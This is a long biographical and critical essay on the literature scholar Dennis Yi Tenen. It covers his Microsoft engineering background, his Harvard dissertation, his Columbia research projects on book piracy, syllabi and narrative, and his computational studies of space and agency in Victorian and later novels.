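# Dennis Yi Tenen: from software engineer to literature professor at Columbia

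## Software engineering at Microsoft and training in literature

Dennis Yi Tenen teaches English and comparative literature at Columbia University in New York, where he is an associate professor. He studies how people write and read with machines. His best-known book, *Literary Theory for Robots* (2024), treats artificial intelligence as the product of centuries of shared human labor. *Plain Text* (2017) is about digital text, and a third book, *Author Function*, is under contract with the University of Chicago Press. Columbia University's *Dennis Yi Tenen* lists research interests ranging from literary theory and the history of the book to computational narratology, which studies how stories are built by using programs to measure features of many texts. He published his earlier work as Dennis Tenen.

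Tenen wrote software for Microsoft before he taught literature, and editors who introduce him tend to mention it. TIME's contributor page, *Dennis Yi Tenen*, describes him as "originally a software engineer at Microsoft". Harvard Gazette's *How I learned to stop worrying and love AI* (2024), an interview about the robots book, calls him a "software engineer turned English professor". His background attracts interest because few literature professors have worked on commercial software, and because people who know something about both code and prose have been in demand since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. How much the credential matters depends on what he did at Microsoft and what he had already studied when he got there.

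Tenen's academic training is in comparative literature, the study of literature across languages, periods and media, with a strong emphasis on theory. Columbia hired him in 2012 to work in digital humanities, which is humanities research that uses computational methods or studies digital culture, often in teams. He defined the field more broadly in *Faculty Q&A*, a Columbia News interview (Glasberg 2014), including "cultural preservation and professional reform" alongside computing. He described its members as pragmatic people who like to cooperate and organize their work in projects.

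### From a small press to Microsoft

Tenen says he got his start with computers through desktop publishing in the early 1990s, when personal computers were beginning to let small firms lay out pages without a typesetter. In Publishers Weekly's *Automating Intelligence* (2023), he recalled finding a job with a small press in Birmingham, Michigan, that published books for cardiologists.

In college he studied political science and comparative literature. *Dennis Tenen*, a profile on the academic recruitment site AcademicJobs, lists degrees from the University of Michigan in 2001, with high honors in both subjects. He told Glasberg that he worked his way through college, first as a web designer and then as a software engineer. None of these accounts mentions a degree in computer science, and he seems to have learned engineering on the job while studying literature. He remembered comparative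 literature in the late 1990s as "a radical field", with room to experiment in practice as well as in theory.

Accounts of Tenen's job at Microsoft differ somewhat. According to Publishers Weekly, Microsoft hired him "to do websites" after he finished college with a degree in comparative literature. His own site describes him as a former engineer "in the Windows group". AcademicJobs lists him as a software engineer in the WebTV, Media Center and Windows XP groups from 2000 to 2004. A start in 2000 would fall before his 2001 degree, which fits his 2014 recollection of engineering work during college but fits his 2023 recollection less well. An internship or a student contract would reconcile the accounts, but that is a guess.

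AcademicJobs is the only source for the product names and the dates. Where its profile can be checked against other records, it has the title of Tenen's dissertation and the year of his doctorate right, but it is wrong, or at least imprecise, about a fellowship he held at Harvard. The three product groups are probably correct, since they are consistent with what Tenen writes. Media Center was an edition of Windows XP, and both would come under a "Windows group". The exact years are less certain.

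All three were consumer products. WebTV was a box that connected a television to the internet over a telephone line, for households that wanted the web and email without buying a computer. Windows XP, released in 2001, ran on a very large share of the world's home and office computers for most of the following decade. The Media Center edition, released a year later, let people use a remote control to play music, look through photographs and record television from across the room. Working on these products meant thinking about screens, menus and the patience of ordinary users. It was not artificial intelligence research, and the language models that Tenen later wrote about (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) did not reach the public until well over a decade after he left.

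Two further claims about this period are hard to assess. Glasberg reports that Tenen holds a software design prize from Microsoft, but does not give its name, its year or the product it was for. Tenen writes that his code "runs on millions of personal computers worldwide". This was surely true in the 2000s for anyone who contributed to Windows XP. Microsoft stopped supporting XP in 2014, but later versions of Windows inherited a good deal of older code, so the claim may still be true in some form. Either way, the number reflects how widely Windows is used and gives little indication of how much Tenen contributed to it.

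### The doctorate at Harvard

After Microsoft, Tenen went to Harvard for graduate study in comparative literature. His advisers were Elaine Scarry and William Mills Todd III, according to his own site and a Columbia University profile. Scarry is a literary scholar best known for *The Body in Pain*, a study of how hard it is to put physical suffering into words. Todd specializes in nineteenth-century Russian literature. AcademicJobs also lists a third supervisor, Michel Chaouli, a scholar of German literature, whom the other two sources don't mention.

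Harvard's Department of Comparative Literature lists his dissertation, "The Poetics of Human-Computer Interaction", under 2011–12 in its *Dissertation lists since 1904* (2024). Poetics is the study of how a literary work is put together and how its parts produce their effect. Human-computer interaction is a branch of computer science concerned with how people use machines and how designers can make that easier. A poetics of human-computer interaction joins these two fields, which rarely meet, and treats software, with its windows and commands, as something a critic can analyze like a sonnet or a novel. The subject was an obvious one for a man who had spent several years building such software, but it was unusual for the department. Of the eleven dissertations listed for that year, only his mentions computers in its title; others deal with Paul Celan, Renaissance romance and the African novel.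 The closest to his may be Stephanie Frampton's, on the media history of writing in ancient Italy. Tenen kept using the phrase for a while, and Akademie Schloss Solitude, a German residency for artists and scholars, once announced *Plain Text* with "The Poetics of Human-Computer Interaction" as its subtitle.

Tenen's *Teaching and Advising* lists the courses he helped teach at Harvard, which are indirect evidence of what else he learned there. For most of these years he was a teaching fellow, which at Harvard usually means a graduate student who leads discussion sections and grades papers in a professor's course. The list records what he taught rather than what he read, but leading sections on Tolstoy for a term requires some knowledge of Tolstoy's work.

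His earliest listed teaching was in Russian literature. In the fall of 2005 he taught in a survey of the twentieth century with Svetlana Boym, a theorist of nostalgia who had earned her doctorate in the same department in the late 1980s, and the next spring he taught in a course on the nineteenth century with Todd. He later taught in two moral reasoning courses, one with Roberto Unger and Michael Puett on "Self, Serenity, and Vulnerability" and one with the philosopher Richard Moran on "Self, Freedom, and Existence". He also tutored literature students from 2007 to 2010 and taught in a survey of nineteenth-century English literature.

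Judging by the titles and his short descriptions, nothing on the list before 2008 involves computers. In spring 2008 he taught in "The Art of Numbers", an undergraduate seminar on data visualization and quantitative reasoning led by the astronomer Alyssa Goodman, and he returned to it in 2010. Also in spring 2008, he lectured at Tufts University on "Future of the Book". The former engineer seems to have spent his first years of teaching at Harvard as a fairly conventional literary scholar with a strong Russian side, and to have brought his technical interests back into his teaching only after he had that grounding. Goodman's seminar is notable because scientists practice drawing charts that do not mislead, but literature departments seldom teach this skill, and he would need it for the computational studies of fiction he published later.

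Tenen taught his last Harvard course, "Experimental Criticism", with Jeffrey Schnapp in spring 2012, by which time he had gone from teaching fellow to lecturer. The course combined a seminar with a digital humanities lab. Schnapp is a medievalist and Dante scholar who, according to Harvard GSAS's *An Expansive, Plugged-In Vision for the Humanities*, founded a collaborative lab to try out new ways of making and spreading knowledge. The lab, metaLAB, dates from 2011, and its output includes museum installations, software, data visualizations and experimental books. Tenen was there in its first year or so, and metaLAB's *Dennis Yi Tenen* still lists him as an affiliate.

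### The Berkman fellowship

By then he also held a fellowship for the 2011–12 academic year at the Berkman Center for Internet and Society, a Harvard research program that has studied the internet and its effects since 1997. When the center announced that year's fellows, it wrote that he would research online communities "and the ways in which they create cultural capital", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the knowledge, taste and credentials that give a person standing. The announcement also mentioned that he would join Columbia's English faculty the following year, so he apparently had the job before the fellowship began.

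The other new fellows that year were unusual company for someone finishing a doctorate in literature. They included lawyers, a prosecutor from Taiwan, economists and sociologists. Benjamin Mako Hill, then a doctoral student at MIT, wanted to know why some volunteer projects online attract contributors while most do not. Andrés Monroy-Hernández was studying software that helps amateurs work together. Tenen's topic was close to theirs, and he joined metaLAB and the center's Cooperation Group, which did empirical research on how people cooperate over networks.

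The notice for a talk Tenen gave in April 2012, Berkman Center's *The Growth and Decay of Shared Knowledge* (2012), begins with the observation that knowledge contracts as well as grows, because new facts and theories push out old ones. Tenen planned to examine the common metaphor of information as a living organism, including what kinds of "lifeforms" it would imply and what evolutionary pressures would act on them. He also planned to discuss how one might empirically model people's intuitions about fields of knowledge, and to end with the health of academic publishing. The close look at a metaphor would be familiar to a literary critic, while the modeling is closer to what an engineer or a social scientist would do.

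Tenen's fellowship at the Berkman Center lasted one year, although AcademicJobs calls him an academic fellow there from 2011 to 2016. The center then listed him as a faculty associate, a looser affiliation for professors based at Harvard and elsewhere, in 2012–13, 2013–14 and 2015–16. The renamed Berkman Klein Center did not include him in the community it announced for 2016–17.

### Did he change careers?

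In 2014, Glasberg asked Tenen why anyone would give up software engineering, a career many people want, for a doctorate in comparative literature. "In retrospect, I never did change my careers," Tenen answered, explaining that he was still trying to understand culture through computation, and computation as a part of culture.

A fair amount of evidence supports him. He worked on books with computers before college, studied literature before or during his time at Microsoft, and then wrote a dissertation about how people deal with software. Literature was there from the start, at least as a degree subject, so the label "engineer turned professor" wrongly suggests a technician who discovered novels later.

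But Tenen said this "in retrospect", as a new professor whom Columbia had hired for this combination of engineering and literature, and any past looks coherent from that position. His job and daily work did change, since a survey of Russian novels has little in common with a set-top box. He has also used the label himself. The notice for the 2012 talk calls him "a recovering software engineer", a joke that assumes a break with his earlier career, and the shorter of the two biographies on his site mentions the Microsoft job in its second sentence.

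In a later interview with Gurung (2025) for the magazine Public Seminar, he told the story in yet another order, putting his undergraduate and graduate education in literature before the engineering. That can't be right for the Microsoft years if the other dates hold. He wanted to convey a habit of mind. "Engineering is a question of poetics," he said, explaining that an engineer who takes a toaster apart asks how it is made, and that he asks the same of a book.

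The habit is real, but engineering may not be its only source. The Russian Formalists, critics of the 1910s and 1920s, made the same question famous. Boris Eikhenbaum published the essay "How Gogol's 'Overcoat' Is Made" in 1919, and a student who taught Russian literature alongside Boym and Todd would very likely have known it. Tenen could have picked up the question at Microsoft or in the seminar room, and quite possibly met it in both. On the whole, his 2014 answer is more accurate than the label if read as a claim about what interested him, not about how he earned his living.

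## Posts, research groups and teaching at Columbia since 2012

Columbia's English department hired Tenen in 2012 after searching for a young scholar interested in "either new media or computational approaches to literature", and he worked in both. Nicholas Dames, who chaired the department, told Glasberg that Tenen was "the easy choice" because no other candidate combined practical knowledge of digital tools with such a wide theoretical understanding of them. Dames was talking to his own university's news service about a recent hire, so some generosity is to be expected.

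Tenen started as an assistant professor and was still listed at that rank in Columbia University's *2019 Faculty Distinction* (2019), a booklet of faculty honors. In his website biography, Tenen (2024) calls himself an associate professor, so he was promoted sometime between 2019 and 2024.

### The Experimental Methods group

Tenen has done much of his research at Columbia with others. In his first two years he helped found Studio@Butler, a workspace in the university's main library, and took part in the Digital Storytelling Lab. He also co-founded the Group for Experimental Methods in Humanistic Research.

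The group has four clusters, each with its own projects. The Literary Modeling and Visualization Workshop applies data science to the study of narrative. Members of the Embodied Space Lab read texts and places by walking and making maps. The Knowledge Design Studio works on unequal access to books and on the future of publishing. According to the Group for Experimental Methods in Humanistic Research, the studio's moderators are Alex Gil, of Columbia's libraries, and Kaiama Glover, who teaches French at Barnard College. The fourth cluster, Epistemic Action, covers advocacy, including training camps and legal reform, on the principle that criticism should lead to practical work.

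Tenen led the Rikers Story Bot project with Columbia's Center for Justice between 2015 and 2018. He and his colleagues held three four-day coding workshops in and about Rikers Island, New York City's main jail complex, and ran a storytelling program on Twitter for more than a year.

One of the group's interests is "minimal computing", which means using no more hardware, software and bandwidth than a job needs. The Digital Storytelling Lab connects the term with global access, privacy, open data formats and decentralized systems. When a scholar publishes an edition as a few simple files, for example, a reader with an old laptop and a slow connection can open it without paying for a license. If the same edition needs a database and a dedicated server, somebody has to maintain them for as long as anyone wants to read it. Tenen's first book, *Plain Text*, grew out of this interest.

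### Three team projects

The Piracy Lab began work in 2013 with Tenen as principal investigator. In *Book ’em* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2013), he called it "a scrappy little outfit" and said it was still looking for money. The idea came from conversations in comparative literature departments. People from India, China and Russia kept telling him that they had reached their graduate programs thanks to a particular book-sharing site, because the English-language books they needed were too expensive or not sold at home.

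The lab's professors and graduate students started with Library Genesis, a site based in Russia, and downloaded more than a million posts from its forums. They wanted to know how many people were involved in the piracy and whether they had a political agenda or were closer to collectors. Early on they saw a core group who, Tenen said, "never seem to sleep". They also drew up an ethics charter under which members would neither condone nor condemn any exchange of information, would keep nothing that could identify their sources, and would use licensed books only for their metadata, such as titles and dates.

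The main result came a year later. *Book Piracy as Peer Preservation* (Tenen and Foxman, 2014) describes a "shadow library" under the name Aleph. Maxwell Foxman was then a doctoral student in communications at Columbia. He and Tenen withheld the names of some sites, but Aleph is almost certainly Library Genesis.

Its design was partly a response to the weaknesses of older sites. One of these, library.nu, held more than 400,000 books but probably depended on a single administrator, and it closed for good in 2012 after publishers went to court. Aleph's volunteers spread the risk:

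- They gathered collections that already circulated in universities and on the gray market, and gave each file a name computed from its contents, which made duplicates easy to find.
- They let anyone copy the software and run a mirror of the whole site.
- They released the books in large bundles through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to each other.

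By January 2014 Aleph held 1,021,000 books and over 15 million articles on an annual budget of $1,900, or about a fifth of a cent per book. That figure leaves out the volunteers' time and the equipment of everyone who shares the files, which is partly why it is so low. Tenen and Foxman write that Aleph rivals Google Books, which is generous, since Google had scanned more than 20 million volumes by then.

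Tenen and Foxman's central argument is that book pirates are closer to librarians, who share a collection but also guard it. They call this "peer preservation", in contrast to "peer production", the usual scholarly term for projects like Wikipedia, in which loosely connected volunteers share what they make. Much of their evidence comes from the pirates' rules. Contributors must supply a cover image, sample pages and carefully formatted metadata with each book, and expect that a collection at least 50 percent larger will absorb a smaller one. Over time, rules like these favor veterans over newcomers.

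However, these rules come from a much larger file-sharing forum where Aleph's members were also active. Aleph's own forum was open to anyone interested, so the evidence supports the argument better for the larger forum than for Aleph. Tenen and Foxman admit that their results are "merely speculative at the moment" and suggest that the large dataset they had collected could be used to test them. Counting how many newcomers kept posting from year to year would have been a good first test.

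The second project, Open Syllabus, was larger and has lasted longer. Tenen was one of three principal investigators, with Joe Karaganis of the American Assembly, a policy institute associated with Columbia, and Alison Head of the University of Washington. The Sloan Foundation gave them $210,000 for 2013 to 2015 to collect and analyze course syllabi. Tenen hoped to learn from the syllabi how knowledge changes over time and how universities have changed with it.

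Singapore Management University Libraries describe Open Syllabus as a citation index for teaching. The project's software extracts the assigned works from each syllabus and converts them to a standard form, so researchers can count how often teachers assign a book. The team released its first database in 2016. The next version was more than five times as large, with about seven million syllabi from 2,500 universities, according to EdScoop's *Database of 7 million syllabi pulls back the curtain on higher ed*.

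Open Syllabus has been independent of the American Assembly since 2019, according to its *about os* page. By May 2026 it had 32.9 million syllabi, up from 18.9 million two and a half years earlier, according to Open Syllabus' *Spring 2026 Update* (2026). The update gives totals of 8,620 colleges and 94 million citations, while Open Syllabus' *Dataset Documentation* gives about 11,000 and 147 million for the same version, possibly because they count differently. Only around half of the syllabi contain assigned readings. About three quarters come from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, so the collection is a better guide to teaching in those countries than worldwide.

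Tenen helped start Open Syllabus, but most of its growth came after the grant he shared had ended. Karaganis has been its public representative in recent years.

Science Surveyor was the best funded of the three, with a $500,000 award from the Brown Institute for Media Innovation, which Columbia and Stanford run together. Tenen led it with Marguerite Holloway (journalism) and Laura Kurgan (architecture) at Columbia, and Dan Jurafsky (computer science) and Daniel McFarland (sociology) at Stanford. They wanted to use computational analysis of the scientific literature to help journalists see where a new paper fits in its field. The award paid for several students between 2014 and 2016, and Nieman Lab and the computing magazine Communications of the ACM covered the project. It seems to have had less lasting output than Open Syllabus, which still publishes new data. Tenen's own contribution is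 also hard to identify, because the project had five leaders from four or five disciplines.

### Teaching: the lab course and the Core

In spring 2014, Tenen taught "Illicit Knowledge", a course on the Piracy Lab's subject for graduate students and undergraduates. Half of it was an ordinary English seminar, with discussion, writing, and reading on censorship, whistleblowers, copyright, and the line between remixing and plagiarism. The other half was a semester-long research project using large datasets about information piracy.

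He told Glasberg that lab sessions usually began with a huddle, in which each group reported its progress. The students then split up according to what they wanted to do. Some wrote code on a cloud server to work with the data, and others designed a website. Those who preferred traditional research wrote position papers, annotated bibliographies and ethics charters like the one the Piracy Lab had needed for its own work. Sometimes people were arguing, and at other times they worked quietly with music on.

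Tenen wanted engineering students to think about the cultural effects of their programs and liberal arts students to get excited about programming. He also hoped both groups would leave with a portfolio to show employers. He described the course while he was still teaching it, so his account is better evidence of its design than of what the students learned. The arrangement clearly helps literature students who cannot program, because they can contribute to a data project from the first week, but they may stay with the bibliography and never work on the code.

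He has taught other courses on this model. In his first semester at Columbia, he and the historian Matthew Connelly taught "Hacking the Archive", also a seminar with a lab. In 2018 Tenen, the historian Pamela Smith and the computer scientist Steven Feiner won $150,000 from a Columbia fund to develop a course on computational text analysis, which they taught together the following spring. Tenen and Smith later received a Provost's Interdisciplinary Teaching Award of $20,000 for a course on technical texts. He has also taught computing to data journalists, and his course "Literature in the Age of AI" covers a subject close to that of his 2024 book.

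He teaches much more traditionally in the Core Curriculum, the small seminars on major works that Columbia College requires of its undergraduates. He taught Literature Humanities, which begins with Homer, in his first year, and Contemporary Civilization, on moral and political thought, in his second. He told Glasberg that Plato and Hume "don't need help from multimedia", and recalled spending two hours with a class on one paragraph of John Locke. But he encouraged students to keep their laptops open, and during that discussion one of them found language in the New York Penal Code that closely matched Locke's. His one technical proposal for the Core was an online forum where the thousand or more students taking it could discuss the same book.

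### The Narrative Intelligence Lab

Tenen founded his current research group in 2025 with Moacir P. de Sá Pereira, the research data librarian at Columbia's libraries. The Narrative Intelligence Lab studies how stories shape what people believe, both privately and in groups. In a letter dated February 27 of that year, Tenen (2025), in *Lab Founding Goals & Description*, set out three lines of research:

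1. Collective cognition, or how people think, write and create in groups.
2. Influence, which includes plagiarism, the reuse of text, and writing that follows a formula or comes from a program.
3. Group thought and communal storytelling, from the way experts talk among themselves to conspiracy theories and propaganda.

In the letter, Tenen also explains why literary scholars should want a laboratory. He wants to "move beyond the single authorship model in the humanities", in which scholars typically work and publish alone. He prefers to combine close interpretation with counting, and wants members to meet regularly, divide up tasks and aim for specific publications. He adds that many scholars lack the training in methods that would let them collaborate, so the lab plans workshops and certificate programs. A Columbia research institute supports the lab, according to Incite Institute's *Columbia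 University Narrative Intelligence Lab*.

Most of the Narrative Intelligence Lab's work extends what Tenen was already doing in "Illicit Knowledge" and the Experimental Methods group. Its projects include studies of fictional space and character and research on online conversations about vaccines. Another project deals with an unofficial Bengali version of the video game *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, which fans pirated, patched and played in cyber cafes.

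The study with the clearest design is *Keyword Injection*, on political language, by Bandaranayake, Karim and seven colleagues, including Tenen and de Sá Pereira. It starts from a memo in which Newt Gingrich's team listed words for Republicans to use, among them "family", "pride" and "freedom". Gingrich, who became Speaker of the House in 1995, described his aim as "reshaping the entire nation through the news media". The researchers treat the memo as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that lets them compare what happened before and after, and follow the listed words through the congressional record to see how they spread.

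The team dates the memo to 1995, but cites a newspaper from December 1994 for what Gingrich "later" said about it. The words also match a well-known list that GOPAC, his political action committee, circulated in 1990. If the memo is older than the team assumes, part of the "before" period actually came after it. Republicans also took control of the House in January 1995, which changed who was speaking and which bills they were speaking about. That alone might make "family" more common. Comparing the listed words with similar words that were not on the list would help separate the memo's effect from that of the change in control. The team reports "a pattern of influence over time" but has not posted any figures, so it is too early to say how much effect the memo had.

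In a talk at Harvard in September 2025, Tenen presented a different approach to influence. According to the talk's announcement, metaLAB's *Narrative Intelligence* (2025), he has been having language models converse with one another to study their techniques of persuasion. Researchers can run the same argument between models hundreds of times, change one instruction and keep a complete transcript, which is hardly possible with human volunteers. The transcripts can show which techniques a model uses and which ones persuade another model, but a person might find the same argument unconvincing. Tenen would need human readers to test that, and he has yet to publish results from this work.

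### His position in late 2026

Tenen is still an associate professor of English and comparative literature, and neither the department nor the Incite Institute lists a newer title for him. Columbia University describes him as co-director of the Narrative Intelligence Lab. Two years earlier, he said he co-directed the Center for Comparative Media. The department's profile no longer mentions the center, so the lab may have replaced it as his main administrative role. He co-edits On Method, a book series at Columbia University Press, and sits on the executive committee of the university's Institute for Comparative Literature and Society, according to the institute's *Dennis Tenen receives Lenfest Distinguished Faculty Award*.

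Tenen was one of eight winners of the Lenfest Distinguished Faculty Award in February 2026. The deans who choose the winners call it "the highest honor we bestow upon individual faculty" in Arts and Sciences, and it comes with a three-year stipend that recipients can spend as they like. Columbia University's *2026 Lenfest Distinguished Faculty Awards* (2026) praises his research in computational humanities, media and literary theory, and gives equal space to his "varied and original pedagogy", his mentoring and the partnerships he has built outside Arts and Sciences.

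## Plain Text and the computational study of fiction

*Plain Text: The Poetics of Computation*, published in June 2017, takes up the subject of Tenen's dissertation. Tenen (2017) argues that people's ideas about text come from paper and no longer match the physical conditions in which they read and write. He also treats a choice of technology as a theoretical and political commitment, even when it feels like a matter of convenience.

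Tenen gives his clearest account of the problem in *Laminate Text*, an essay from the same year. When he borrows an electronic book from the New York Public Library, he writes, the file may be in the city or on a rented server in New Jersey, and the book disappears from his devices when the loan ends. He can't say where the text is, only "that it sometimes appears on my screen".

### What is under the word "cat"

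Plain text is the simplest case. If someone types "cat" and saves it as a plain text file, the file contains three bytes, written as 63 61 74 in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that uses two digits per byte. Each byte stands for a letter in ASCII, a table of character codes from the 1960s. Any program that supports ASCII can display the word, even one from the 1970s.

If the same person saves the word from Microsoft Word, the document can look identical on screen, but the result is a .docx file, a compressed package of about a dozen smaller files. One of these contains the text, wrapped in tags that mark paragraphs and formatting. Others list the styles, the fonts and the color theme, and another usually records the author's name and the date of the last change. The package typically takes up more than ten thousand bytes. Because it is compressed, searching the raw file for 63 61 74 normally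 won't find the word.

Tenen prefers plain text for his own work. In 2014 he and Grant Wythoff published a tutorial, "Sustainable Authorship in Plain Text". A note at the bottom of his online list, *Publications and Works in Progress*, credits a plain text editor and Markdown, which marks headings and emphasis with ordinary punctuation.

But even ASCII has codes for actions as well as letters, such as 0A for a new line and 07 for ringing a bell. These codes are a legacy of the telegraph, where Tenen begins his history of how writing separated into layers. He calls the result "laminate text", meaning one piece of writing that occupies several surfaces at once, each with its own physical properties.

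The oldest layer is control code. The Baudot telegraph alphabet gave every character five signals of equal length, which suited machines better than Morse code, and it set some combinations aside as commands. The same stream could then carry words for a person and instructions for the receiving machine. Few people could read the codes without training. In 1911 the inventor Hyman Goldberg tried to solve this with a controller that ran on paper sheets with holes shaped like English letters, so a person could read the same holes that moved the levers.

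Magnetic storage made the marks invisible. Operators of the Mark III, a calculator that Harvard completed for the US Navy in 1950, had to type each number twice because they couldn't see what they had recorded, and a bell rang if the two entries differed. IBM's magnetic tape typewriter of 1964 let typists backspace over their mistakes, but they couldn't see the stored text either. The American inventors Robert Youngquist and Robert Hanes wrote that buyers had "balked at losing the ability to check recorded information visually". They designed a viewer in which magnetic crystals, floating in liquid between two plates, showed the outlines of the marks on a tape.

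Screens, the third layer, gave writers something to look at again. Tenen picks Douglas Engelbart's 1968 demonstration of a computer display system in San Francisco as the turning point. But software creates a new picture on the screen from the stored marks, and the picture isn't guaranteed to match them. According to the publisher's chapter summary, *Table of Contents for Plain Text*, Tenen also writes that a screen redraws itself about 60 times a second, so a digital word is technically an animation even when it looks still.

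### Who controls the layers

For Tenen, power belongs to whoever can work on the layers that readers can't see. A bookseller can end a reader's access to a book, and a news site can choose different headlines for different visitors. A government can stop a text from reaching the screen without readers knowing that anything is missing. *Table of Contents for Plain Text* traces how file formats, which began as instructions for page layout, came to also serve intellectual property rights and surveillance. The chapter on formats ends with the "smart document", which can enforce rules about what, how and where people may read.

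The history explains well why readers can no longer see stored text, but not as well how companies gained power over it. Magnetic storage made writing invisible to everyone, including the companies, and anyone with a free program can still read "cat" off a disk. Encryption and the license behind it stop a reader from keeping a library e-book, and a publisher could drop both without changing the hardware. Tenen mentions sealed and encrypted drives, but he blames the physics too much when he writes that magnetic media created "a new kind of illiteracy".

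Leonardo's *Review of Plain Text* praised the book as "a vibrant call to rethink the two culture debate", the old argument about the gap between the sciences and the humanities. Hayles (2018) discussed it over four pages of Critical Inquiry in *Dennis Tenen. Plain Text*. In *Book Review*, a post on his blog, Eden (2023), writing from outside the universities, called the introduction and first section "very challenging" for anyone new to philosophy and literary criticism, though he went on to find "something quite wonderful". That difficulty is a drawback because Tenen wants literary scholars to work out the future of reading with engineers and lawmakers.

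A more basic objection is that most readers don't need to know any of this. A student can read *Middlemarch* on a phone and write a good essay about it without knowing what a byte is. Tenen partly agrees, and tells his own students to buy any edition of an assigned novel. But he argues that not knowing can do harm in other cases. A journalist who deletes a source's name on screen, for example, may leave copies on the disk and on remote servers, where a hacker or a state could find them. This argument is convincing for documents that change or that somebody is watching, but less so for a novel that is the same on every device. The book's closing claim, that the right to share, repair and modify texts underlies the possibility of interpretation, therefore seems too strong.

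### Measuring fictional space by counting things

Tenen calls his approach in the book "computational poetics". As Eden quotes him, it is "a strategy of interpretation capable of reaching past surface content" to the platforms underneath. He contrasts it with "distant reading", which looks for patterns across large collections of texts. But he has also done distant reading, and his main contributions to computational narratology are two articles in the journal New Literary History.

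In the earlier paper, *Toward a Computational Archaeology of Fictional Space*, Tenen (2018) proposes measuring space by the objects a text mentions, because most places in fiction aren't labeled with a phrase like "in Spain" that a program can easily find. In Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, for example, Gregor Samsa's bedroom feels cramped because he keeps turning and falling among large pieces of furniture.

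The idea has several sources. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll described an animal's world as the set of things it can sense, which for a tick are very few. In 2012, UCLA anthropologists published a study of middle-class American homes in which they photographed almost everything and counted the possessions in each room. Tenen also revives the scholarship of Boris Iarkho, a Russian critic who worked in Siberian exile and sorted more than 400 word stems by hand to compare Corneille's comedies with his tragedies.

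Tenen used 64 Victorian novels, with more than 11 million words in total. David Elson, Nicholas Dames and Kathleen McKeown had already labeled each of them by setting (urban, rural or mixed) and by first- or third-person narration, so he could not bend the labels to suit his measures. His program worked in two passes:

1. It analyzed the grammar of each sentence and collected nouns in certain positions, mainly the objects of verbs and prepositions.
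2. It looked up each noun in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. It kept seven categories, including artifacts, food, animals and plants, threw out feelings, people and other non-things, and listed places separately.

Tenen tried this on the passage in *Wuthering Heights* where Mr. Lockwood inspects his guest room. The program returned 17 nouns, including "door", "bed", "couch", "window" and "necessity", which WordNet lists as an object in one of its senses. Three of the 17 are places, which leaves 14 things in a passage of about 120 words, or one every nine words.

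Tenen calls this number of words per thing "clutter distance". His other main measure is "diegetic density", the number of things per distinct named place in the story ("diegetic" means belonging to the story's world). He also calculated a version of each that counts repeated names only once. The table gives the correlation of each measure with urban setting and with third-person narration. The p-value, in brackets, is the chance of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relationship.

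| Measure | Urban setting | Third-person narration |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter distance | −0.110 (0.388) | 0.338 (0.006) |
| Clutter distance, unique things | 0.125 (0.324) | 0.134 (0.291) |
| Diegetic density | 0.313 (0.011) | −0.108 (0.394) |
| Diegetic density, unique things | 0.083 (0.512) | −0.118 (0.352) |

Two of the eight correlations stand out. Urban novels have more things per place than rural ones, though not a greater variety of things. First-person narrators mention things more often than third-person narrators, possibly because they are characters who notice the objects around them. Each relationship accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between novels.

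In Tenen's analysis, *The Pickwick Papers*, *Bleak House* and *David Copperfield* all score above 90 for density, against a median of 54. The urban novels of Arthur Conan Doyle and Robert Louis Stevenson score around 20, which is surprising for Doyle, since detective stories are supposed to be full of telling objects. Tenen points out that when Holmes and Watson move into Baker Street, Watson describes the rooms only as "cheerfully furnished". In Jane Austen's novels, an object appears about every 29 words, compared with an average of 18, because her rooms are full of people instead.

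He also found that density fell from mid-century onward. This contradicts the usual view that fiction filled up with goods as consumer culture grew.

However, diegetic density should rise with a novel's length, and its definition doesn't correct for this. A long novel keeps mentioning things at a fairly steady rate but names fewer new places as it goes on, because its characters return to the same rooms. *Bleak House* has roughly 350,000 words and Doyle's *A Study in Scarlet* fewer than 45,000, so part of the gap between Dickens and Doyle may just be the length of their books. Shorter novels late in the century could also explain some of the decline, and a difference in length could explain the urban result. Taking samples of equal length from every novel would show how much of these differences remains. Clutter distance doesn't have this problem, so the finding about first-person narrators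 is more reliable.

Tenen describes his sample as small and writes that his methods "are not meant to prove anything", only to direct a critic to passages that deserve a closer look. He takes seriously the critic Stanley Fish's warning that anyone who counts features of a text will find some pattern. He replies that a critic needs a theory of why a pattern should exist before counting, and he prefers simple measures that other people can check. The method works well for finding the Baker Street passage, but the claim about a whole century needs more evidence.

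### The airport as a character

The second article, *Distributed Agency in the Novel*, is about who acts in a novel. Programs that detect characters usually look for names, gendered words, speech or signs of a mind. Tenen writes that the house in *Bleak House*, the wheat in Frank Norris's *The Octopus* (1901) and the airport in Arthur Hailey's *Airport* (1968) are not characters by these tests, although readers feel that they drive the story. He had been working on the problem for several years, and *Selected Talks, Workshops, & Conferences* lists a Harvard talk on Hailey's novel in April 2018.

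Distributed agency is the idea that an action people attribute to one actor may be the work of many people, institutions and things. When an airport closes a runway, for example, the decision involves controllers, managers, rules, machines and the weather. Tenen wants a definition of agency broad enough to cover both the airport and its general manager, and a program that can recognize both. Researchers could use such a program to find novels in which institutions take an active part rather than just serve as settings.

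His method is again grammatical. In *Culture, Theory, Data*, the introduction to the journal issue, Underwood, McGrath and colleagues (2023) report that he examines the role such entities play in sentences, in a genre he calls the "organizational novel". He finds that an airport or a railroad tends to receive action and seldom starts it, even when it is central to the story. Underwood and colleagues do not say how strong this tendency is.

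Lines that Tenen quotes from the novels show the pattern. "You should have married the airport, not me," the manager's wife tells her husband. The airport is the object of "married" and does nothing in the sentence, yet it has taken over the marriage. In *Bleak House*, John Jarndyce gives "this house its little mistress", where the house is also a grammatical object. The wheat is an exception, at least in the passage Tenen chooses, where it moves and grows while the people around it are compared to gnats.

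This finding makes detection harder. A program that looks for whoever performs the actions will miss the airport, just as a program that looks for names does. If it also counts whatever receives action, it will pick up ordinary objects, such as the doors and handkerchiefs in Dickens. Frequency would help, since a novel about an airport mentions it often. A rule about which nouns can stand for a group of people would also help, but it would exclude the wheat. Grammar can show that an institution is central even when it doesn't act, but a critic still has to explain why it feels like an agent.

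Even ordinary human characters are difficult to detect. *Computational Representations of Character Significance in Novels* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which older methods, built as a chain of separate steps, found a larger share of the characters than language models did. It also showed a need for better coreference, which means working out that "Mel", "he" and "the manager" are one person. Language models have improved since, and a researcher can now ask one whether the airport behaves like a character, but the answer would come without the explicit, checkable steps that Tenen values.

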